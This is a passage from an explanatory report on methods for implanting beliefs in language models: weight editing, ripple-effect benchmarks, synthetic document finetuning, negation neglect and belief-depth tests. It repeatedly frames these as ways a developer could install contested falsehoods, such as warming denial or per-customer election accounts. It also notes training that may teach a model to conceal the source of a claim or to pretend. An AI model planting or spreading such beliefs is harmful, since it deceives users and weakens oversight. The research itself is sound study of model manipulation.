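R holds the gaps between the new values and the current ones. C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ, which the editor estimates from ordinary text and multiplies by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT can edit a whole batch of facts because it accepts a close fit. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, so no single matrix has to change much. Inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J took about seven and a half hours.

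MEMIT gives up some accuracy on old facts to store new ones, and the damage builds up over many successive batches of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each change to W to directions that existing keys do not use. For a simplified example, suppose every key has three numbers and the third is zero for all existing facts. A change that affects only how W multiplies the third number cannot alter those facts. Such a change can still store a new fact with the key (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), because that key's third number is not zero.

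Real keys have thousands of numbers, and the unused directions rarely line up with single entries. Fang and colleagues find them from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is close to zero for a direction that existing keys hardly use. They collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything outside those directions. Since PK₀ is approximately zero,

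(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀ = V₀,

and existing keys still return their old values. The change that AlphaEdit adds to W is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys from earlier edits, which also need protection, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change from growing too large.

The table gives CounterFact scores in per cent. In the Llama 3 tests, the 2,000 edits arrived in successive batches of 100.

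| Method | Model | Edits | New answer preferred | When rephrased | Neighbouring answers right (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |

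AlphaEdit stores new facts very reliably, but the fall from 89.5% to 67.9% in the last column shows that its protection is limited. The proof covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. CounterFact tests subjects that closely resemble the edited ones, and the keys for these similar subjects may not be in the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores for Llama 3 but found that the method's advantage was uneven across newer model families. The method's performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, as did the models' general abilities.

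### Following one edit through its consequences

CounterFact asks about the edited fact and about facts that should stay the same. It does not ask about facts that should change as a result. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, named these further changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark's six criteria then require the following:

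| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling, because the relation runs both ways. |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's profession. |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe, because Prince founded it. |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name. |
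| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before. |

RippleEdits contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND on models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, so a wrong answer suggests that the method changed the fact but not what follows from it.

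Average scores were between 38% and 66%. The models scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every test, but did much worse on other consequences. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, it scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Relation specificity was also about 38%, so edits often changed facts that should have stayed the same. All the models in these tests are small by today's standards, and larger models did better with ROME, which is some reason to expect higher scores from current models.

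A subject's popularity also made a large difference. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because facts about popular subjects have more other facts depending on them. If they are right, contested political subjects should be among the hardest to edit, since training data covers them extensively and connects them to many other things.

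As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI has not published, averaged 77.7% to 90.3% on the three sets of facts with the same kind of prompt. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, 71% of those with the prompt were answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% of those after ROME, which more often led to a wrong object or unrelated text.

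These models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in their prompt, so their poor scores after editing were partly due to the editing method. But a model can reason from a claim in its prompt without believing it.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tested more thoroughly whether edits change the answers to questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. For example, "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" depends on three: Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, he works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The editor then changes two facts, so that James Watt created WALL-E and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. The model has already learned that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, so its answer should now be Beijing.

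The main dataset has 9,218 such cases with invented edits, and a second one has 1,868 cases with real changes, such as a new British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 cases in their experiments with invented edits. They wrote each question in three ways and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Questions correct | Questions correct when reasoning in steps |
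|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains but combined them correctly only 40.5% of the time, so some of the failures after editing come from weak reasoning. The edits caused the drop from 40.5% to about 7%. Zhong and colleagues also prompted the model to write out its reasoning, which in principle turns one hard question into several easy ones. This helped after ROME, but the score was still only half its level before editing.

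The lookup account of the feed-forward layer may explain why. ROME makes its change at the key for the subject's name. The question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, so that key does not appear where the edit would act. If the model identifies the university only in a later layer, it has already passed the edited one. The same account explains why edits work in only one direction. An edit affects "The Space Needle is in", which contains the edited subject, but not "A famous landmark in Paris is". Meng and colleagues note that the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

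Zhong and colleagues propose MeLLo, which stores the edited facts in an external list instead of changing the weights. It has the model split each question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against the list. MeLLo did much better than the methods that edit weights. Like the "Imagine that" prompt, it gives the model the new claims as text.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

RippleEdits and MQuAKE both test consequences that are certain to follow, but most consequences of a political claim are only probable. To test probable consequences, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the right probability for every claim. They used names and relations from the database Wikidata to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences, which state about 100,000 basic facts. Some relations depend on others. For example, where people studied affects what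 they probably do for a living. The researchers then trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

An ideal Bayesian agent learned from the same sentences by counting. If a corpus contains N sentences about where a person studied, and n of them name a particular school out of M possible ones, the agent gives that school the probability

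(n + 1) / (N + M).

To predict how likely the person is to have a given occupation, it multiplies the share of each school's graduates who have that occupation by the probability that the person attended that school, then adds up the results.

Suppose there are three schools, and eight sentences say a woman attended school A. The agent gives A a probability of 9/11, or 82%. An edit then changes her school to B, and the agent treats the edit as 1,000 new sentences saying she attended B. The probability of B rises to 1,001/1,011, or 99%. If 70% of B's graduates are politicians, the agent should now be about 70% confident that she is a politician.

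Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and edited the model with a very small LoRA adapter (rank 1), an approach that other researchers have found competitive with ROME. Where an edit should have changed the answer about a related fact, such as a person's occupation, the results were:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: model gives the agent's answer | 90% | 100% |
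| Related fact about the same subject: model gives the agent's answer | 97% | 1% |
| Edited fact: average gap between model's and agent's probability | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Related fact: average gap between model's and agent's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

In one case, the edit changed the university that a woman called Grace Stone Coates had attended to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update her occupation. The edit also did not get the model to accept the sentence saying that her attendance there "is true".

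This is the clearest evidence that an edit can succeed completely while leaving related beliefs as they were, so a correct answer to the edited question is no evidence that those beliefs have changed. However, the model was tiny, and it broke the rules of logic even before it was edited because it had never learned what words like "not" and "true" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer should expect 1% from a current model.

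### Why the consequences do not follow

A belief's consequences depend on its meaning, but an edit spreads according to which weights the model uses. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a way to measure whether the two coincide. For any question and answer, they compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how much a small increase in it would raise the probability of the answer. They then compare the gradients for two facts:

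GradSim = cos(g, h),

where g is the gradient for the fact to be edited and h is the gradient for a related fact. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The reason this might matter is simplest to see for a small training step. If an editor moves the weights by a small amount η along g, the probability of the related answer changes by approximately

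η |g| |h| × GradSim,

where |g| and |h| are the lengths of the two lists. With a GradSim near zero, the related answer hardly moves, however strong the logical connection. ROME and MEMIT do not take steps of exactly this kind, so whether the measure works for them is a matter for experiment.

Qin and colleagues tested it with both methods on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, using questions from RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and how well an edit spread was as high as 0.85. They illustrate three kinds of failure with an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian:

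- **Negation:** The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit raises the probability of "Syria" after both.
- **Over-rippling:** When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer is closer to that of the edited fact.
- **Other languages:** An edit in English often has no effect on the same question in Chinese. The gradients for the two versions have a similarity near zero.

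An edited model could give different answers about the same election in English and Chinese, which would matter to a developer whose model serves several countries.

The evidence for GradSim is only a correlation, as Qin and colleagues say. Their results also fall into two clusters, roughly successes and failures, so the high correlation may mainly reflect the difference between the clusters. GradSim also did not predict what happened to facts that should have stayed the same. Still, the account fits the other results well. Different names for Prince probably lead to similar keys, and edits carry over between them, while his siblings' professions are stored elsewhere and edits seldom reach them.

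### Editing the consequences as well

If editing a claim doesn't also change its consequences in the model, a developer can work them out first and insert them along with the claim. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules. If an edit changes who a person's mother is, for example, the rules can generate the matching changes to the person's siblings and aunts.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine a problem with this approach in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Related facts often have similar keys but need different values, and changing many of them puts nearby facts at risk. On GPT-J, five existing methods updated an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also cite other 2026 work that links ripple effects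 to entanglement between the model's internal representations of facts, which is similar to the GradSim explanation.

Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation (JNO), plans all the new values together before it touches the weights. It minimises

Σ −log p(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

For each fact i that should change, kᵢ is its key, vᵢ its planned value and oᵢ the answer it should produce. The first sum rewards values that produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes, especially when dᵢ is high, which means that kᵢ is close to the key of a fact that should be preserved. The third, taken over pairs of facts, penalises very different values for facts with similar keys, where sᵢⱼ is larger the closer the two keys are. The constants α and β set the balance between the sums. JNO then checks the plan and rejects the whole edit if the main claim,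 or more than one of its consequences, would probably not produce the intended answer. Otherwise it writes the values using AlphaEdit's projection.

The scores below are percentages for Llama 3 8B on 839 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. "Reasoning" covers questions that combine the edited fact with another.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Reasoning | Aliases | Other relations kept | Other answers kept |
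|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2023, because Cohen and colleagues left out failed edits, while Huang and colleagues counted every request and applied the edits one batch after another. More importantly, Huang and colleagues gave every method in the table a list of consequences to insert, so the scores measure how well a method stores consequences that someone has already worked out. The model may have inferred none of them. Even with this list, JNO fails on about four in ten reasoning questions.

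Some of JNO's advantage comes from rejecting edits. It rejected 3.7% of the requests on Llama 3, and without that check its logical generalisation score falls from 72.1% to 66.4%. But the check could hinder a developer who wants to install a particular outlook, because JNO may reject the claims that fit worst with what the model already knows.

Listing the consequences of an edit was also fairly easy for RippleEdits. When Huang and colleagues checked a sample, about 95% of the generated consequences were correct. But the benchmark covers relations such as family, place and employment, which follow simple rules. There is no comparable rule for working out what else must change if the Earth has not warmed.

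### Claims that need paragraphs to state

An editor could write the denial of warming as the triple (Earth, temperature change since 1950, none). The model might well then give the new answer to the direct question and to most rephrasings of it. But a coherent denial also has to explain the temperature records, for example by a fault that all the record-keepers shared, and a triple has no room for such an explanation. Hase and colleagues point out that many facts are too complex to state unambiguously as one prompt and one answer. Meng and colleagues say that MEMIT does not cover reasoning about time or space, or mathematical and procedural knowledge. A claim about a trend in a series of measurements involves most of these.

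The developer could break the explanation into hundreds of triples, one for each dataset, institution and scientist. MEMIT and AlphaEdit can store that many. But the developer would have to enter every consequence by hand, and the edits would do little to connect them. If a user asked a question the developer had not foreseen, the model would often answer based on the old worldview.

Weight editing is better suited to a claim that fits in one short sentence, has few consequences and needs no explanation, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. Slocum and colleagues found, however, that AlphaEdit did not implant even simple claims deeply. Weight editing could also suit a developer who only wants to change the answer to the direct question. A model can learn a contested claim together with the reasons for it only if its training includes text that explains those reasons.

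## Retraining on documents written for the new belief

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes documents supporting the new belief, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were more pretraining data. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) presented the method as a general way to change a model's beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues later refined it.

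### Describing a world in which the claim is true

The developer starts with the universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues wrote one for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, which come from a well-known number sequence. Their invented account credits the discovery to a researcher in 2018, cites an analysis of 14 million trades, and attributes the effect to the brain's response to patterns in nature. It adds that a Swiss hedge fund predicted prices better once it took the effect into account, and that sceptics used to dismiss such patterns as superstition.

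The context supplies evidence, a cause, some consequences and a reason people used to think otherwise, so the model does not have to work these out as it would after a one-line edit. To train a model to deny warming, a developer could specify that all the record-keepers used the same faulty method to adjust old thermometer readings, that nobody applied this method to rain gauges, and that glaciers shrank for some other reason. The model would then have a reason to reject the thermometer readings but not the same people's rainfall records. If the developer leaves out a consequence, the model that writes the documents may invent one, possibly a different one each time.

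### From one description to 40,000 documents

A language model then turns the context into documents in five steps, shown here for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F:

1. It summarises the context as a list of key facts, such as the oven temperature that professional bakers use.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as cookery textbooks, trade magazines and oven manuals.
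3. It expands each type into specific ideas, such as a magazine article on energy bills in commercial bakeries.
4. It writes several documents for each idea, with the whole universe context in its prompt.
5. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any statement of the true fact.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts contradicted that context, and rewriting repaired them. With the bug fixed, rewriting gives only a modest benefit. Slocum and colleagues found that a second round of rewriting adds nothing.

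The documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 contains about 20 million tokens. Writing a set cost roughly $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and $16 with an OpenAI model. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus was about 300,000 times as large as one set.

Wang and colleagues collected real articles about events that happened after a model's training data ended, and compared them with the same amount of synthetic text. The model learned about equally well from both, so using machine-written text does not seem to make retraining less effective.

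### Training on the documents

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant, on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used a LoRA adapter and a single pass through the data. Each synthetic document began with a short tag, which they left out of the loss. If the tag takes up the first m tokens, the loss for the document is

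loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t > m.

The model therefore reads the tag but does not learn to write it.

The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up its new belief in unrelated conversations. One of the false claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained only on documents about Relyvrio may mention the drug even when a user asks how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The model can learn from the tag that tagged text is about the drug, and from the web pages that other text usually isn't. The belief still carries over to ordinary conversations, which have no tag. These precautions greatly reduced stray mentions, though the final models still made them somewhat more often than the original model.

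A developer can also use synthetic documents earlier in training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places them between pretraining and the later training on behaviour, to teach a model about the principles its developer wants it to follow.

### Which features of the documents matter

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues began with a poor set, full of vague statements, placeholders and contradictions of the universe context. They had Claude rewrite it several times, correcting a different weakness each time. Making the documents consistent with the context increased belief substantially, as did stating its content more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. The original Llama model rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

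Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents with famous people and institutions, with fictional ones, and with none at all, and the resulting models believed the claims equally. Earlier research had suggested that reliable-looking sources might make a difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. A developer who wants a model to distrust climate scientists therefore probably needs documents that describe the scientists' errors, and can't rely on the name of a rival institute.

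To test the effect of document diversity, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to write them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the test asked about the claim directly, but much worse when a question depended on the claim only indirectly. A developer who tested only direct questions would therefore miss the benefit of varied documents.

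Less plausible claims need more documents. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge kept rising with more. For these claims, repeating a small set of documents worked less well than using a larger set. One such claim was that human reviewers always skip any code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

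A developer can estimate in advance how hard it will be to train a model to believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions before retraining, each with a true and a false option, and recorded the probability it gave to the false one. On most of their measures, this probability explained roughly 60% of the variation across 24 claims in how well the training worked. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well. A developer could use the multiple-choice test to rank the claims in a planned worldview by difficulty and write more documents for the hardest.

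Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article about SDF before applying SDF to it, and the model came to believe the new claims just as strongly as it would have without that training. Wang and colleagues recommend in the article that anyone who uses SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model so and announce it publicly. Given Slocum and colleagues' result, disclosing the use of SDF in general terms may not undo the revision.

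### Telling a story or giving an instruction

The framing of the training data affects whether a model learns to believe a claim or only to pretend it does. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats instead of documents. In each chat's system prompt, they told the model that a set of claims was false and that it had to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt after training, the model did not believe the claims at all. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

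In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison. They chose 12 events for which the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome to a false alternative, and prepared two training sets for each. They produced the first with a prompt that told the model to answer as if the false outcome were true and never admit that it was false. The prompt for the second described a world in which that outcome had happened, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed the prompts before training, so both sets simply asserted the same falsehood.

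To see what remained of the old belief, they used a probe that scores how true a statement appears from the model's activations:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. A positive result means that the true version still ranks above the false one. For most of the events, the result was below zero after training on the story, so the false version had overtaken the true one. The instruction changed the model's answers too, but left more of the old belief in place. It also caused more harmful behaviour on unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 events.

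Training a model to stick to an official position may therefore do something close to suppressing the old belief, even though the model gives the desired answer every time. Training it on documents that describe a world where the position is true is more likely to make the model believe it.

### Documents that deny a claim

Finetuning works badly with documents that state the old belief and then explain why it is wrong, though a developer might prefer to argue the model out of the belief this way. Slocum and colleagues saw a sign of this when they began every synthetic document with a warning that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief only in the most implausible claims.

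Researchers who studied the effect systematically in May 2026 called it negation neglect. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that presented each claim as true. Before and after each document, they added several sentences stating that the story was fabricated. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim and tested each copy with 50 questions.

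| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without denials | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with denials before and after | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with denials, placed in the prompt | 15.3% |

The last row shows that the model could understand the denials when it read them in a prompt. In training, the denials made almost no difference, even when the researchers put one immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Training a smaller model on documents that labeled a claim fictional, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, still raised belief from 12% to more than 97%.

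Denials did work when they were in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". In tests of two claims, belief in the denied claim was 0% for one and 7% for the other. The second concerned an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but sometimes still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank about his job.

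The training loss explains part of this. Training on a document that contains "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold" makes that sentence more probable, even if the surrounding sentences state that it is false. If the document instead contains "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the model learns to predict the negated wording.

The loss does not fully explain why a model comes to believe the claim, because the model could learn to write the false sentence only in documents that carry a warning. The researchers showed that this is possible by training a model on the documents and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of the answers endorsed it. This model predicted the documents as well as one trained without the answers, but it still rejected the claim. When the researchers removed the answers and kept training on the documents, the model soon believed the claim. Nobody has yet explained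 why training seems to favour belief even when the model can predict the documents equally well without it.

One objection is that models don't believe Harry Potter is real, even though the novels describe his life as fact. This is probably because pretraining also includes many texts that discuss him as a character in a book, whereas no such texts competed with the six invented claims. The experiments trained adapters on finished models, so negation neglect may be weaker in pretraining.

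A developer who wants to remove a model's belief that the Earth has warmed might train it on the passage "Scientists report that the Earth has warmed since 1950. This is false." The first sentence repeats the belief, and the second may have little effect. The experiments tested claims that the model initially disbelieved, so they don't show how much such a passage would reinforce a belief it already holds. Still, it would be safer to write "The Earth has not warmed since 1950" and to spend most of the document describing what happened instead.

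Some developers leave the old claim out of the documents. In Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline, a final editing step deletes any allusion to the true fact. Omitting it is harder on a contested subject, because users will quote the old account and the model will need to answer it. The documents then have to mention the old claim and deny it in the same sentence.

### Recalling a fact without using it

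Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, described a different problem in May 2026. Models it had trained on a new fact stated it correctly when asked, but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. For example, a model might learn from its documents that European regulators prefer code that guards against unexpected errors, then not apply this when asked to reorganise a company's software. Training on documents about the specific situation, such as European rules for reorganising software in the relevant programming language, made the model more likely to use the fact.

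A model that can recall a claim but doesn't act on it does not believe it in the sense used here. Slocum and colleagues' models used most of their new facts in practical tasks, so the problem is not universal. Slocum's group and Apollo trained different models and set them different tasks. Apollo's staff also suspect that the problem is less severe in larger models.

They dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, so that the fact would come up more readily. This involves a trade-off, because those precautions keep the fact out of unrelated answers. A model with a revised account of the economy should use it in a budget forecast that never mentions the revision, but should not bring it up in a conversation about gardening. The most effective remedy was to put the prompts from the test tasks at the start of the training documents, but some models then began to write like web pages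 and became much worse assistants. The developer of a public chatbot also could not use this remedy fully, because nobody can list in advance everything users will ask.

Apollo's synthetic text was also repetitive. At one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in its documents. Varied documents help a model apply a claim indirectly, so this repetition may worsen the recall problem. The staff reduced the repetition by adding randomly generated names to the prompts, along with a list of names and phrases to avoid. They also recommend reading about five documents closely and correcting the universe context before generating the rest.

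### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Ordinary SDF requires new documents and a new training run whenever the developer changes the claims the model should believe. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with one by training a model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its system prompt. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF.

They generated about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to politics, and had a language model write documents that assumed each one. Every training example begins with a fact f in the marked field, followed by a document about it. The loss counts only the document:

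loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | f, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The fact changes from one set of documents to the next, so memorising any single fact is not enough. The model can do better by learning how people write when the fact in the field is true. Sutradhar and Roger also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with the field empty or irrelevant, so that it would otherwise behave as before.

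They then tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, an average gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. Writing more documents about each fact helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, which counted only answers that did not cite the prompt, the rate was 0.21 with one document per fact and 0.32 with 500.

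Sutradhar and Roger's test facts came from the same generator as their training facts, so they also tried false claims from two public datasets and found lower rates of belief. By the same strict count, belief in these claims rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the generated test facts.

Beliefs supplied this way are also easier to dislodge. In one test, a user asked the model about the claim, then objected twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The model gave up the claim more often than models that learned it through ordinary SDF. This is a serious weakness on contested subjects, where many users will object.

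A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the supplied fact in about 90% of its answers but usually attributed it to the prompt. No more than 20% of its answers followed the fact without citing the prompt. With smaller models, Sutradhar and Roger reduced these attributions with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this may teach a model to stop naming its source without making it believe the fact any more.

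If the method became reliable, a company could sell the same model to all its customers, set a different account of an election for each, and change any account without further training. The model would return to its original beliefs whenever the field was empty, so its own worldview would not have changed. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for research and do not recommend it for deployed models.

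## Testing whether the model acts on and defends the new belief

A developer who has trained a model on 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F still has to find out whether the model believes the claim, and asking it directly isn't enough. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They looked at whether a model uses the claim on related subjects (generality) and whether it keeps the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness). They also used probes to examine the model's activations. Standard probes classified most claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, but probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught all but the most plausible SDF claims.

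### Twenty-four false claims

The researchers chose 24 false claims and sorted them into four classes by how hard each claim should be to implant. Two of the classes depend on the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Claims | What they contradict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall. |
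| Subtle | 5 | Specialist knowledge | Young children dream only in black and white. Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Reports of a recent event | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Nothing in the training data | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class because ordinary recipes everywhere contradict it. The temperature is off by 100 degrees, and the full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

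Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using prompting, AlphaEdit or SDF. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim, meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and made an edit for each one. For SDF, they trained the model on synthetic documents and web pages as described above.

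AlphaEdit was awkward to use on claims of this kind. The edit "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the state, year and subject makes the sentence clear but the key less precise, because the activations at the end of a long phrase carry information about everything before it. Writing many more versions of each edit did not reliably help.

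Claude also judged the answers. It read each one beside a description of the true world and a description of the false one, and decided which of them the answer fitted. The researchers mostly left unclear answers out of the count, so that

belief rate = answers fitting the false world / (answers fitting the false world + answers fitting the true one).

Suppose a model writes ten recipes, of which six use the false temperature of 450°F, one uses the true 350°F and three give no temperature. The belief rate excludes the last three, so it is 6/7, or 86%, although the false claim appears in only 60% of the recipes. A high rate therefore shows that the model usually gives the false claim when it gives either one, but not how often it gives the false claim overall.

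### Does the model use the claim?

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways, and the cake claim shows what each involves:

- **Practical tasks.** The model writes code for a smart oven, or builds a web page with a sample recipe. The instructions list tools and requirements, as they might at work, and leave the temperature to the model.
- **Causal implications.** The model answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery should have. The question doesn't mention the claim.
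- **Fermi estimates.** The model makes a rough calculation of a quantity that would be different if the claim were true, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

The budget question requires the most steps. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost $14,000 each. If an oven lasts ten years, replacements cost $14,000 a year on average. If constant use at 450°F shortens its life to seven years, replacements cost $20,000 a year. A model reaches the higher figure only if it recalls the temperature, works out how the heat affects an oven's life, and uses that in its calculation. Nothing in the question prompts it to recall the temperature.

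Prompting and SDF did well on all three tests, though both did worse on egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. In one practical task, the model had to repair a trading program after researchers had implanted the false claim about traders and Fibonacci ratios. The SDF model built the invented effect into the program and cited the invented research, and the prompted model did much the same. The AlphaEdit model listed Fibonacci levels among several ordinary indicators, as real trading software often does, and never used the invented effect.

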